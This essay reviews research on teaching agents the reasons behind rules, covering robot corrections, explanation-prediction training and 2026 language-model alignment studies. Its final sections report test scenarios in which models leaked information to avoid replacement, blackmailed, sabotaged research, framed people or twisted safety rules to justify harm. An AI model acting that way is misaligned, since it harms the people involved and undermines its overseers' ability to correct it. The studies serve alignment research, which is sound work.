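A robot can appear to understand a correction without having the reason for it. In an example from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a user tells a robot carrying coffee, "Don't spill on my laptop." The robot's new path avoids both the laptop and a phone, but its internal representation includes only the laptop. If the objects were arranged differently, the robot could carry coffee over the phone. A person who knew that coffee ruins electronics would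 protect the phone wherever it was. The paper's method lets the user inspect and generalise the representation, so she can correct the omission before an accident.

Teaching an agent general rules can help more than giving it individual corrections. *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (2026) compared ways of teaching an agent to assemble unfamiliar parts. Over 40 episodes, the agent's mistakes hurt its performance less when a teacher stated general rules as well as naming the parts. Remembering specific corrections gave no reliable advantage over learning the names alone. The agent recognised the parts about equally well in all three conditions, so better vision doesn't explain the difference.

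Agents don't necessarily form such rules themselves. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (2026) tested language-model agents that write notes to themselves while learning hidden rules, some of which concern groups such as an airline alliance. When the agents had only feedback on their answers, 91% of the notes from two methods recorded only the specific cases the agents had met, or nothing relevant, while 6% named the group or listed its members. Stating the lesson helped only with methods that save a rule when they update their notes. Similarly, if the lodger explains that his drawer is private because of his letters, but the robot's memory keeps only that the drawer is off limits, the robot can't use the reason later.

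### Training agents to predict explanations

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, made explanations part of an agent's training. They define an explanation as words that connect a situation and the agent's behaviour with the structure of the task. "Turning on the oven heats it up, to prepare for baking" is an explanation under this definition, but "The oven is silver" is one only if the colour matters to the task.

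Their simulated agents had to find the odd one out among four objects. In the most relevant experiment, the correct object during training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, for example the only red one, the only square one and the only striped one. An agent could therefore earn every reward by attending to just one of these features. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had been using.

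Without explanations, agents chose by colour 55.4% of the time, by shape 24.2% and by texture 15.4%. Other agents received the same rewards but also learned to predict explanations that mentioned just one feature. They chose by that feature 95.5% of the time when it was colour, 87.5% when it was shape and 86.2% when it was texture. The explanations taught agents which feature to use when the rewards didn't specify one, just as more varied recordings can teach a robot whether to follow the scene or the words.

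The agent didn't read these explanations before acting. Its network had a shared memory that fed several outputs, one that chose movements and another that produced text. Leaving aside a term for reconstructing the image, which some agents also had, training minimised

L = L_reward + 0.033 × L_explanation.

The first term is the usual loss for learning from rewards. The second is the sum of −log p(w) over the words w of the correct explanation, so it is large when the network gives those words a low probability. To predict an explanation about shape, the network has to represent shape in the shared memory, where the part that chooses movements can also use that information. The agent needs no explanations after training.

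Giving agents the explanations as input didn't help, and it hurt performance when the agents also had to predict them, presumably because they could copy the text without learning anything about the objects. Training also penalizes an agent for predicting an explanation badly, but not for ignoring one it receives as input. VLAs similarly learn to ignore instructions when the scenes in their training data already reveal the task.

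The content of the explanations mattered. Random explanations from other rooms were useless, so the benefit didn't come from practice at producing text. Explanations that were about the right room but ignored what the agent was doing worked more slowly on simple tasks and failed on harder ones. Reconstructing the whole image was no substitute for explanations, even though it gives an agent far more information than a sentence does.

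The agents in these experiments may have learned better features without understanding any reasons. Training a network to name shapes encourages it to represent shapes, whether or not it understands why they matter. In the three-dimensional version of the task, sentences that only described the object in front of the agent helped more than sentences that said why a choice was right or wrong. Lampinen and colleagues expect that predictions without language could work as well if they highlighted the same features. The explanations also never gave a purpose. They identified the feature that earned the reward, but there was no reason why an odd shape should be worth picking up, and so no situation in which that reason could stop applying.

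A harder task provides better evidence that agents can learn to find out what matters and act on it, which takes more than a fixed preference for one feature. Only one feature earned rewards in each episode, and the agent had to discover which. It got three practice rounds with a magic wand that could change an object's colour, shape or texture, so it could turn one object red, pick it up and see whether that earned a reward. In a fourth round, without the wand, it had to choose by the right feature for a larger reward. Agents trained with explanations succeeded in 96.9% of easy episodes and 90.5% of hard ones, while agents trained without them succeeded in about 24% of both, roughly what guessing would give. On the hard episodes, descriptions of objects weren't enough, and agents needed the sentences about why a choice had succeeded or failed.

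However, the agents started with no knowledge of language and needed many repetitions of similar sentences, whereas a person can use an explanation the first time she hears it. Current robots with pretrained backbones start with far more knowledge, so they might need fewer repetitions.

### Language models that learn the reasons for rules

Two experiments from May 2026 taught large language models reasons for behaving in certain ways. These models act only through text and software, but many robots use similar ones as planners. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents about how they should behave and why, then on examples of the behaviour.

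Their simplest experiment has the same structure as Lampinen and colleagues' test with colour, shape and texture. They first trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by the value of affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations that expressed these preferences. Each copy generalised according to the reason it had learned. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

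According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention the two together.

The design would also work well with a kitchen robot. Two copies of the robot could learn from the same recordings of bowls being put in the drawer, one told that plastic melts and the other that the owner likes a clear stove. The tester would then put a steel bowl on the stove and a plastic one on a hot radiator. The first robot should move only the plastic bowl, and the second only the steel one. If both robots did the same thing, the explanations would have made no difference to their behaviour.

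Li and colleagues also tested whether giving reasons works better than adding more rules. They wrote three documents with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one instead added enough detailed subrules to match the second's length. In the test, the model managed a company's email, discovered that it might be replaced, and could try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking information. Reasons and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour, so some of the benefit may come from detail of any kind. Reasons were better than subrules at stopping the model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify causing harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation was 20% with rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

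One would expect this if the models had learned what the rules were for, since a rule's wording is easier to twist than its purpose. But examples alone can sometimes achieve as much. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, it did about as well on the email test without the documents as with them. Both versions had almost stopped misbehaving, so a harder test might have shown a difference.

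*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 on examples with and without reasons. In the tests, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in very similar situations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the responses in the examples also discussed the ethics of the situation, misconduct fell to about 3%.

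A smaller set of conversations did equally well, although it looked nothing like the tests. In these, the model advised users who faced ethical dilemmas and never had to act on its own. It then applied what it had learned from discussing other people's choices to its own. Robots with a good planner but an unresponsive VLA fail to make this step from judgement to action. But the examples with reasons were also better written in general, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reasons contributed. The researchers had a model revise each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values, and without this revision misconduct was 19%. The revision may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it.

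Training close to the test can also hide a lack of understanding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations much like the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on the test-like situations.
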